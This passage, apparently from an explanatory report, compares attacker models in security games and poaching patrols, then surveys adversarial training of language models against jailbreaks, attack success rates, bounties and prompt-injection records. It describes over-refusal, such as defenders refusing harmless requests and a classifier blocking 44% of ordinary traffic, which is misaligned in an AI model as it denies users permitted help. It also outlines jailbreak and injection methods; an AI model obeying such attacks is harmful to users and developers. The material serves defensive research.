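Pita, John and colleagues tested MATCH and BRQR on 363 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who played 8,823 games in total. In each game, three guards protected eight gates, and the participant saw the chance of a guard at each gate and both sides' rewards and penalties before choosing a gate to attack. Participants earned $1.50 plus 15 cents for every point they scored in a small sample of their games. Two extra games had an obviously best gate, and the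 researchers discarded the results of anyone who missed it.

The experiments compared MATCH with BRQR in games with 104 sets of rewards and penalties. Four sets came from earlier research. MATCH did significantly better in two of them, and neither method was clearly better in the other two. The team chose the other 100 sets to range from cases where the two methods gave nearly the same plan to cases where they disagreed strongly. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of these and BRQR in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. MATCH used β = 1 throughout, without tuning.

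Quantal response described these attackers poorly. Their choices differed significantly from its predictions in 83 of the 100 cases. Even in the other 17 cases, where the fit was better, BRQR won only 3 and MATCH won 2.

BRQR may have lost to MATCH because it used the wrong λ. To test this, the team took 15 of the cases that MATCH had won, re-estimated λ for each one from the choices people had already made in it, and ran the games again with 41 people. MATCH won 8 and the other 7 had no clear winner. The new estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value learned from one set of payoffs did not reliably predict behaviour under another. Because BRQR had lost all 15 cases the first time, the re-test cannot show how often a well-tuned BRQR would win overall.

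### A better model of the attacker

A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replied that the fault lay in this particular model and that modelling attackers was still worthwhile. They kept the random element of quantal response but replaced the attacker's expected result with a simpler score:

w₁ × chance of a guard + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

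They called this model subjective utility quantal response (SUQR). It assumes people take a weighted sum of the features they see instead of multiplying probabilities by payoffs. The team estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from the choices of 33 people in ten games. At these weights, raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points deters people about as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points. SUQR's predictions were consistent with people's choices in 51 of the 100 cases from the previous study, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

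In the new experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table compares the best response to SUQR with MATCH at β = 1 by counting significant wins across 22 sets of payoffs.

| Attackers | Targets | SUQR wins | No clear winner | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, with weights from the 8-target games | 24 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
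| Online workers, with weights re-estimated for 24 targets | 24 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues also built a version of MATCH that measured the attacker's sacrifice with the SUQR score and used SUQR to choose β. Against this version, the pure modelling method won only 5 cases and lost 3. Much of SUQR's advantage seems to come from knowing what attackers attend to, and a method that limits damage can use that knowledge too. This supports combining a model with a limit on damage, as an RNR does, although neither study included an RNR.

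The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. They were slightly better attackers than the online workers. When the team fitted ordinary quantal response to both groups, λ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers. At those values, if two targets differ by one point, an expert would pick the better one 71% of the time and a worker 68%. The experts also gave penalties about twice as much weight, relative to the chance of a guard, as the workers had in the original estimate.

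Even against the experts, the plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse than the SUQR plan in all 22 cases, significantly so in 19. SUQR's lead over MATCH was smaller than with the online workers, perhaps because SUQR's weights came from online workers. Its six wins to MATCH's three are weak evidence either way. It was also harder for any difference to reach significance, because there were fewer experts than the 45 or more workers in each online comparison.

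In these games, unlike in field studies, the researchers set the payoffs, saw every choice and could try two defences on the same people. The results are good evidence of how people choose from a short list when they know the odds, but much weaker evidence of how an attacker who risks prison would behave. In the 2012 games, participants who finished below zero did not have to pay anything back, so the penalties were milder than they looked. Nobody could spend months preparing or look for a way in other than the eight gates. The defender also knew exactly what each attacker stood to win, whereas real attackers' aims are uncertain and some attackers may hide them deliberately.

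### Predicting where poachers will go

Poachers in many parks catch animals with wire snares, which rangers try to find and remove. Protecting a park is a security game with thousands of targets and records of real attacks. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) uses these records to predict where rangers are likely to find poaching. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), Xu, Gholami and colleagues tested PAWS in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia.

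The team picked areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and sorted them into high, medium and low predicted risk. Rangers then patrolled these areas without knowing which group each belonged to. The table gives the share of patrolled one-kilometre squares in which they found signs of poaching.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 33% | 24% | 20% |
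| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 47% | 21% | 8% |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 32% | 8% | 0% |

The ranking was right every time, but the Srepok results are more convincing. At Murchison Falls the rangers walked further in the high-risk squares, perhaps because their own intuition matched the system's predictions, and searching more tends to turn up more poaching. In the first trial they covered about 4 km per high-risk square and 1.3 km per low-risk one. They found poaching less often per kilometre in the high-risk squares, but that measure is biased against those squares because each square could count only once, however many snares it held. In the first Srepok trial the rangers put similar effort into all three groups, and the difference was still large.

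During the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. This increase is harder to interpret because there was no control group. The number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016, and snares may have built up in areas that nobody had patrolled for a long time.

The blind trials tested the predictions, but not the patrol plans that PAWS can compute from them. Xu, Gholami and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty increases snare detection by 30% on average, but this figure comes from scoring the plans with the system's own predictions. Their method sends fewer patrols to places where the prediction is uncertain, so that rangers can be more confident of finding something. A data biased response would send more patrols to such places, because it assumes the worst wherever the defender has no observations. The PAWS approach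 makes sense for a ranger who wants to remove as many snares as possible this month, but over several years it could leave poachers with areas that rangers don't visit and have no data about.

### Poachers who move next door

Patrols can also change where poachers go. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, looked for this effect in records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, another Ugandan park, for 2010 to 2016. A simple comparison would be misleading, since rangers who patrol an area more this month also find more there. The team therefore modelled the chance of finding poaching in a square as

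logistic(attractiveness + β × current patrols + γ × past patrols),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. (This β has nothing to do with the one in MATCH.) Each square has its own attractiveness, β captures how much harder looking helps, and γ captures the response to earlier patrols.

γ was negative in every version of the analysis. For Queen Elizabeth, an increase of one standard deviation in last month's patrols lowered the odds of finding poaching this month by about 15%. Over yearly periods, the reduction was about 26%. Only 111 of the 89,491 patrol observations in the park were direct sightings of poachers, so poachers probably learn about patrols mainly by losing snares. Consistent with this, yearly counts of past finds had a stronger effect than yearly patrol distances.

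One reason for caution is that rangers remove the snares they find, so heavy patrolling last month leaves fewer old snares to find this month even if no poacher has changed plans. Another is that the published coefficients for the two parks are almost identical in several rows, which is surprising for parks with very different landscapes and rates of poaching. It would be unwise to count the two parks' results as independent confirmations.

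To see where the poachers went, the team added past poaching finds in neighbouring squares to the model. More finds in those squares predicted more poaching in the square itself. This is weak evidence of movement, because poaching that spreads over several squares would produce the same pattern. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021), Xu, Perrault and colleagues repeated the test with past patrols in neighbouring squares. More patrols there also predicted more poaching in the square, at all three distances they tried. This is closer to what we would expect if patrols displaced poachers, although some of the effect could arise because rangers patrol more where poaching is spreading.

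### What movement does to the model

An RNR treats the known population as fixed. Suppose poachers set 100 snares a month in two neighbouring areas, 70 in A and 30 in B. Rangers who spend all their time in one area find half the snares there. If they divide their time equally, they find a quarter of the snares in each area, or 25 in total, wherever the poachers put them. According to the model, rangers who patrol only A should find 35.

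If 40% of the poachers in A notice the patrols and move to B, A will have 42 snares and B will have 58. The rangers will then find only 21 snares, fewer than if they had ignored the model.

In the restricted game, the same thing would happen if a free attacker controlled 40% of the snares and put them all in B. The rangers might have set p to 0.9 because 90% of last year's snares fitted the model, but their own patrols have reduced the effective share to 60%. In this example the RNR divides the patrols equally when p is below about 0.71 and sends them all to A when p is above it, so the rangers send every patrol to A when they should divide them equally.

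The RNR's limit on losses still holds, because it already allows for every snare being in B. But the expected gain disappears, because that calculation assumed poachers would stay where they were. A defender should therefore set p to the share of attackers who will still follow the model after seeing the new defence. The defender cannot estimate that share from records collected under the old defence alone.

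One solution is to model the movement as well. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) built deterrence and displacement into their model of poachers, but gave each uncertain parameter a range instead of a single value. They looked for the patrol plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the true parameter values. This method accounts for poachers who move more or less than expected, but not for behavior that no values in the ranges describe.

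*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) describes a method closer to RNR. It learns a distribution of poaching patterns from past records, then plans for the worst distribution within a set distance of it. In tests on simulated data and on records from Murchison Falls, the method reduced average regret by 62% to 74% compared with trusting the learned distribution completely. Setting the distance too large also made the plans worse, so an intermediate setting worked best, as it often did in poker.

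The worst case in this method is milder than an RNR's free attacker. It can make unlikely patterns more common, but it cannot add a pattern to which the model assigns zero probability. The test also scored the new patrols against old records, in which the poachers could not have responded to those patrols.

### Newer results from the field

Prediction methods have continued to improve, but field testing has lagged behind. The method in *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicted poaching in the two Ugandan parks more accurately on average than six other methods, using past records. Slides on the same work, *Saving Wildlife with Generative AI*, show that the researchers were still looking for partners for a field test.

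*Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger field study, covering 11 reserves in southern Africa from 2017 to 2023. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos in these reserves during that time. The reserves spent about $74 million on protection, mostly on rangers, tracking dogs, access controls and cameras. This helped authorities make more than 700 arrests, but the researchers found no statistical evidence that these measures had reduced poaching.

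This does not necessarily contradict the results from Uganda, because patrols that push poachers into the next square can clearly reduce poaching locally while barely changing the total. The attackers also differ, since criminal syndicates hunt rhinos for valuable horn and many people who set snares want meat. Patrols could also reduce poaching without showing a statistical effect, because reserves with the worst poaching may spend the most on stopping it. People who work in conservation often credit patrols. In interviews for *Evaluating synthetic substitutes to reduce illegal harvesting and support species recovery*, 16 of 22 people called them a key reason for a leopard population's recovery, but the interviews recorded opinions and did not measure deterrence.

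Removing the horns did reduce poaching in the rhino reserves. The University of Cape Town (UCT) reports that eight reserves dehorned 2,284 rhinos, which reduced poaching by 78% and used 1.2% of the total protection budget. Dehorning lowers the reward for an attack wherever it happens, so the reserves did not need to predict where poachers would go. The daily limit on the email assistant's payments would similarly lower the reward for an attack. However, some poachers still killed rhinos for the stumps and regrown horn, and UCT warns that others may turn to populations that still have their horns.

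### The snares nobody finds

A dead rhino is relatively hard to miss, but rangers find only an estimated 10% of snares. A snare proves that a poacher was there, but rangers may find none only because they didn't look carefully enough.

Suppose that poachers are active in 30% of squares and that a ranger who visits an active square has a 20% chance of finding a snare. If rangers visit every square twice, they will find nothing in 89% of them, but poachers are active in about 22% of those. Kong and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of poaching and the chance of detection separately. They also train on no more than the latest three years of data, because changes in prices, staffing and land use make older records a poor guide. A park with 20 years of data may therefore have only three years of useful data for predicting next month.

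Detected snares can show which of two areas is riskier if rangers search both equally well, as they roughly did in the first Srepok trial, but they are a poor measure of whether a new patrol plan has reduced poaching. If rangers find fewer snares after the plan changes, the poachers may have given up, moved elsewhere or started hiding their snares better. Regular patrols in randomly chosen squares would help to show whether poachers had given up or moved, but rangers would find fewer snares on those days and could still miss the better-hidden ones.

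## Experiments in which language models are trained against attackers

Researchers who train one language model to attack another can record every attack, whereas rangers learn only about the snares they find. The researchers can also update the defender thousands of times in response. In four recent studies, researchers trained an attacker and a defender together in this way. As in the email company's game, the defender is the system the developer wants to protect.

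All four experiments use reinforcement learning. A model produces an answer, a judge (usually another language model) scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get them past the defender, which receives only the rewritten version. The training also includes harmless requests, so that the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

### Four versions of the game

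In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both attacker and defender. A judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones, and loses points for the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Both sides also earn a bonus for following a set format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the intent of the original request.

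Paulus and colleagues argue that exactly opposed rewards make the attacker's job too easy, because the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither safe nor useful. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender treat harmful requests as harmless and comply with them, or treat harmless requests as harmful and avoid answering them. Gibberish helps neither side, so the game is not zero-sum. The attacker and defender are separate models. The judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models tend to be more reliable at comparing answers.

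Wen and colleagues' method, MAGIC, also uses separate models but returns to opposed rewards, apart from a format bonus for the attacker. The two models take turns learning. The defender gains 1 point for a harmless answer and loses 1 point for a harmful one. It gains another half point for deciding correctly whether to refuse, and loses half a point for deciding wrongly. If half the requests are harmful, a perfect defender averages 1.5 points and a defender that refuses everything averages 1, so the penalty for excessive refusal is fairly small.

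Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, call their method AdvGRPO. They first train the attacker alone, so that the defender does not win too easily at the start. A judge then rates each answer to a disguised harmful request from 0 to 10 for relevance, harm and detail, and combines the ratings into

attack score = relevance × (harm + detail) / 200.

The defender earns 1 minus this score. A relevant, detailed and completely harmless answer has an attack score of 0.5, so the defender earns 0.5 for it, but close to 1 for a flat refusal. The attacker also earns points for the quality of its prompts, and the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests, so only part of this game is zero-sum.

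The defenders were all versions of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, open models from 2024 with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They are much weaker than today's leading models, so the comparisons between training methods are more informative than the success rates.

### Why an equilibrium defender would be safe

Liu and colleagues justify training both the attacker and the defender by proving that no prompt produces an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The proof applies to a simplified game in which the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and 0 for a refusal. If a prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could repeat it and keep the defender's score at −1, so the defender would do better by refusing everything.

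This proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, and then the theorem protects only the average. For example, suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which the best reply is a refusal, so the defender's result is 0. There is another prompt that the attacker never sends. The defender would give it an unsafe answer a third of the time and a useful answer worth 0.5 the rest of the time, for an average of

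−1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.

This prompt never comes up, so the defender loses nothing by handling it badly. The attacker would not gain by switching to it either, so the players are in equilibrium even though a third of the answers to that prompt would be unsafe.

Wen and colleagues rule this out with a stricter requirement from game theory, subgame perfection. They treat each prompt as the start of a separate game, and the defender must play every game as well as possible, including those the attacker never starts. In the example, the defender would have to give the useful answer every time. A defender can still choose at random between answers that tie for the highest score, but none of these can be unsafe because every prompt has a safe fallback.

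They describe the game in the earlier theorem as one in which the players move simultaneously. That is a little misleading, since the defender sees the prompt before answering in both games. The important difference is what each kind of equilibrium requires for prompts that nobody sends.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Both theorems assume that every prompt has a safe answer. This is reasonable for a chatbot if the judge counts refusals as safe. It is less reasonable if refusing can do harm, as it might when someone asks how to help a friend who has overdosed. "Safe" means only that the judge approves of the answer, so the theorems' guarantees don't cover the judge's mistakes.

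This assumption causes a problem when Liu and colleagues apply their theorem to the game they used for training. They treat the additional training goals as limits on the strategies each player may use, and one of these limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. They write that the guarantee still applies unchanged, but the proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the new limit forbids. The proof would need another fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one. Such a defender must be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is the hard part of the problem.

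The first theorem also needs an attacker who can send any prompt. The trained attackers must preserve the intent of the request they receive, and in practice they repeat themselves. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender learned too, no tactic made up more than 30%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of approaches, and neither of two methods for adding variety solved the problem. One increased variety slightly but lowered the attacks' success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A subgame-perfect defender would by definition handle every prompt well, but a defender in training practices only on the prompts it receives.

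Finally, training has to reach an equilibrium, and neither theorem guarantees that it will. Getting close would be enough for most purposes. If neither player in the first theorem could improve its average result by more than 0.05, then no prompt could have an average score below −0.1. But checking that condition would require knowing how well the best possible attacker could do.

Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium, under idealised conditions, but it does not have the same safety property. Their training penalises the defender for moving too far from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to a prompt, and R(y) is the reward for that answer, the best defender gives it with a probability proportional to

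π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

With β set to 0.1, training reduces the odds of an unsafe answer, relative to an answer that scores 1 point higher, by a factor of about 22,000, but the unsafe answer's probability never reaches zero. An attacker could still succeed by making many attempts or by finding a prompt to which the original model nearly always gave an unsafe answer.

### Results on unfamiliar attacks

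All four studies trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as a defender and tested it on the same two public sets of attacks. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. DAN contains jailbreak prompts that people shared online. Each cell gives the result before and after training.

| Study | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | DAN attacks that succeeded | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered |
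|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% |

Training helped in every case, but the table does not reliably show which method is best. The untrained model is the same in every study, yet its failure rate on WildJailbreak ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%, probably because the studies used different judges and settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their defender with AdvGame using success rates that Paulus and colleagues had measured with a different judge.

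The training data also resembled the test attacks more closely in some studies than in others. The first three studies in the table took their training requests from WildJailbreak and tested the defenders on disguised requests from the same collection. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their harmful training requests from elsewhere, which may be one reason more WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against their defender.

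### The cost in usefulness

Attack success rates can be misleading without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless questions. Liu and colleagues tested an existing defence, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 and found that it cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 67.5% to 13.8%. But it also cut the share of harmless questions that the model answered in another test, XSTest, from 92.4% to 0.4%.

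None of the four training methods did nearly that much damage, but some of the declines were substantial. After Paulus and colleagues trained it, Llama answered 69.9% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, down from 98.8%. The larger Qwen model that Wen and colleagues trained answered 88.8% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 93.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a stronger model, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

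Developers can reduce these losses in helpfulness by giving up some safety. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game alone lowered their largest model's AlpacaEval score from 36.9% to 21.0%. When they added examples of ordinary helpful answers to the training, the score rose to 38.1%, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks also rose, from 27.2% to 37.2%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained the same defender against a larger attacker. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

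### Familiar attackers and stronger ones

A poker strategy can do well against its target and badly against everyone else. Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the same is true of attackers trained against language models. They had their trained attacker rewrite 600 harmful requests, once each. It succeeded against the original Qwen model 58.0% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. It also did better than the untrained attacker against three other models. But the defender it had trained with had clearly learned to handle its attacks, which succeeded only 9.0% of the time, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%.

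They then ran five published attack programs against the finished defender, using 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. Each program searches for a prompt that works against the particular model it is attacking. The table also includes two existing defences that need no training. SmoothLLM gives the model several slightly altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote, and Self-Eval asks the model to check its own answer.

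| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-Eval | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.6% | 19.4% | 24.1% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 11.3% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 30.6% | 37.2% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN-turbo | 75.0% | 70.3% | 89.1% | 54.7% |

Attacks succeeded least often against MAGIC in every row of the table, but the strongest attack program still succeeded more than half the time. In a separate test with conversations of up to three turns, at least one of ten attack plans worked for 85.4% of harmful tasks, compared with 94.9% before training. The measured breach rate for the same defender therefore ranges from 9% to 85%. Differences in the requests and the number of attempts explain part of that range, but even with the same requests and judge, the rates in the table run from 11% to 55%.

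Paulus and colleagues found a smaller range of success rates. With ten tries at each HarmBench request, their trained attacker succeeded on 11.3% of requests against the Qwen defender it had trained with. PAIR succeeded on 7.2%, TAP on 10.0% and GCG on 25.3%. All four had succeeded on at least 45% against the original model. GCG needs access to the model's internal calculations and often produces unreadable text. They had deliberately trained their defender against readable attacks, so it makes sense that GCG did best.

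By the end of training, the defenders in Liu and colleagues' experiments gave harmless answers to nearly all of their own attacker's prompts. PAIR still succeeded against the finished 7-billion-parameter defender 18.5% of the time, and AutoDAN 33.6%. Training is therefore very unlikely to have reached the theorem's equilibrium, where no prompt produces an unsafe answer. The results also show that a near-perfect record against the attacker used in training is weak evidence of safety.

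Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their finished defender on fixed sets of attacks, which is weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who adapted to it. Adaptation can matter a lot, since their own larger attacker succeeded on only 33.0% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 with a single message before training. After training against GPT-4.1, it succeeded on 79.5%, and a version that could continue the conversation for up to five turns succeeded on 91.0%.

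The closest equivalent to measuring exploitability in poker would be a similar experiment on the finished defenders, freezing each one and training a new attacker against it until the attacker stops improving. The main experiments in the four studies instead use the attacker that trained alongside the defender, general-purpose search programs or fixed sets of attacks. Most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues examined failed against adaptive attacks, so these defenders might also do worse against an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

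### Why searching gives only a lower bound

As in the larger card games, a search for damaging attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attack may exist. In the HarmBench table, GCG succeeded against the MAGIC defender 11.3% of the time, while plain, undisguised requests succeeded 13.4% of the time. A perfect search would do at least as well as plain requests, because it could send them unchanged. Testing the defender with GCG alone would therefore have underestimated how often even plain requests succeed.

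A weak search can also rank defences in the wrong order. SmoothLLM looks better than Self-Eval against GCG but much worse against AutoDAN, where it does worse than no defence. Self-Eval does worse than no defence against AutoDAN-turbo. To compare two defences fairly, an evaluator should at least put similar effort into attacking both and use the highest rate found for each. By that standard SmoothLLM is better, with a rate of 70.3% compared with 89.1% for Self-Eval, although another attack could reverse the order.

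Combining attacks gives a better lower bound. Paulus and colleagues ran all four of their attacks on the same requests. An attacker who tried all four on each request would succeed on at least 25.3% of them, the rate for the best single attack, and at most 53.8%, the sum of the four rates, if each attack worked on different requests. The published averages do not show where in this range the combined rate falls, but an evaluator with the individual results could count the requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

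If its assumptions held, the equilibrium argument would also determine the value of the game, because a perfect defender would never give an unsafe answer. If we count only breaches, that value would be zero, so any breach rate above zero would be exploitability. The Qwen defender's exploitability would then be at least 25.3 percentage points.

An upper bound like the certificates in Leduc hold'em is much harder to get, because no computer could check every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 pieces, and most prompts sent to AI agents are longer than that. Public attack contests, like automated searches, can't check them all, however many people take part.

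### Fixed and adaptive attackers in training

A developer could approximate a restricted Nash response by taking a fixed share of the training prompts from recorded attacks and letting an adaptive attacker write the rest. None of the four training methods does this.

Liu and colleagues came closest to an RNR by using an even split of unchanged and rewritten prompts, but their unchanged prompts are plain requests rather than known attacks. Wen and colleagues' attacker does start with known attacks, imitating a public collection of 8,800 disguised harmful requests, but it can then abandon those methods entirely, so the collection has no guaranteed share of the later training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding jailbreaks from outside sources to make up for their attacker's lack of variety. They did not try this, but it would be very close to an RNR if the added jailbreaks had a fixed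 share of the training.

Three of the studies provide a rough comparison between the two ends of the RNR scale. A defender that trains against an unchanging opponent learns something like a best response (p = 1), while one that trains against a learning attacker is closer to p = 0. The table gives attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under both kinds of training.

| Study | Opponent in training | WildJailbreak | DAN |
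|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed set of plain requests | 56.6% | 21.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Learning attacker | 48.9% | 22.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Fixed attacker | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Learning attacker | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | Learning attacker | 19.8% | 4.3% |

The results of Paulus and colleagues suggest that a learning attacker is better, since it made the defender safer on both tests and left its usefulness about the same. But it accounts for only part of AdvGame's success, because other choices mattered even more. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when the judge scored answers separately instead of comparing them, and to 49.5% when the training examples were generated with the latest version of each model instead of a running average of recent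 versions.

Wen and colleagues found that a defender trained against a fixed attacker was safer on WildJailbreak but refused more, answering 81.2% of harmless XSTest questions compared with 94.5% for a defender trained against a learning attacker. Another defender, trained on plain requests with no attacker, answered only 49.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. It had presumably learned to treat anything that looked like an attack as harmful, because it had never been trained on harmless requests written in that style.

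These comparisons do not show whether preparing for known attacks makes a language model more vulnerable to new ones, which is the trade-off that an RNR is meant to manage. The tests used fixed sets of attacks, so they cannot show how each defender would do against an attacker who adapted to it. A direct test would be to train several defenders with different shares of recorded attacks, hold back some recorded attacks for testing, and then train a new attacker against each finished defender. If the same defender did best on both tests, there would be no trade-off. Otherwise, the developer would face the same choice as the poker player.

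## Records of attacks on deployed AI systems

A developer needs a collection of recorded attacks to mix them into training, and a company that sets p from its log needs the logged attacks to resemble later ones. Recent records come mainly from AI companies' reports on people they have banned, public attack competitions, bounties for breaking a particular safeguard, and attacks gathered from real use.

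### Who is in the records

The companies' reports cover the people defenders worry about most. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders used Claude to help develop attack tools, and 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The study includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify what each one did, so it probably under-represents people who did very little and omits people Anthropic never noticed. It counts observed actions (13,873 in total) rather than attempts and successes, so it gives no attack success rate.

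Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic says these are the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including job scams and covert influence campaigns.

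Most of these people used a model to harm somebody else. The email company is more worried about outsiders who plant instructions for its assistant, and the nearest public data on them come from the web. Google searched an archive of billions of public pages for prompt injections and found that most of the matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that most of the rest came from site owners who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search left out social media and could not cover private email. It also counted pages, so it does not show whether any of these injections worked.

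Competitions and bounties provide better counts of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition with prizes for the number and speed of successful attacks. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report on a ten-day contest with 11 tasks of increasing difficulty. Bounties usually pay for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly every forbidden question on some subject. Anthropic has run both an invitation-only bounty and a public test of one safeguard.

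| Event | Active participants | Attempts | Successes | Total paid or offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |
| Bozdemir and colleagues | 217 | Not given | 98% finished the first task, about 34% the last | Not given |
| Anthropic's bounty | 183 | 113 reports | No universal jailbreak | $95,000 |
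| Anthropic's public test | 339 | Over 300,000 | Four people passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 |

OpenAI runs similar bounties for questions about biology. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward for later models. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The 2026 announcement gives no figures for attempts or successes.

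The number of participants can overstate how varied the attacks are. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. They identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of the groups, one person had written every attack. If an evaluator built q by counting attempts in such a contest, q would mostly describe the most persistent competitors.

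Much of what is collected from real use is not an attack. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pooled public chat collections with conversations recorded at two DEF CON hacker conventions. In samples checked by hand from the sources most likely to contain attacks, most conversations were ordinary questions or tests of what the model could do. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabelled many of their examples by hand, which left 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where people shared and voted on them, so the more popular ones appear more often in the data, and good methods that attackers kept to themselves are missing.

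### Constitutional Classifiers

One safeguard has faced both generated attacks and large numbers of outside attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate models, called classifiers, to read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. They started from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model wrote example conversations for each subject, and the team varied these, for instance by translating them or adding known jailbreak methods. Another program generated new attacks from descriptions of known ones. The known population was therefore largely synthetic, based on the developers' knowledge of past attacks.

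For the bounty, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype. The 183 who actively participated spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). To win the full $15,000, a participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nobody managed all ten, although nine reports had more than six. But the prototype was far too cautious for general use, because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

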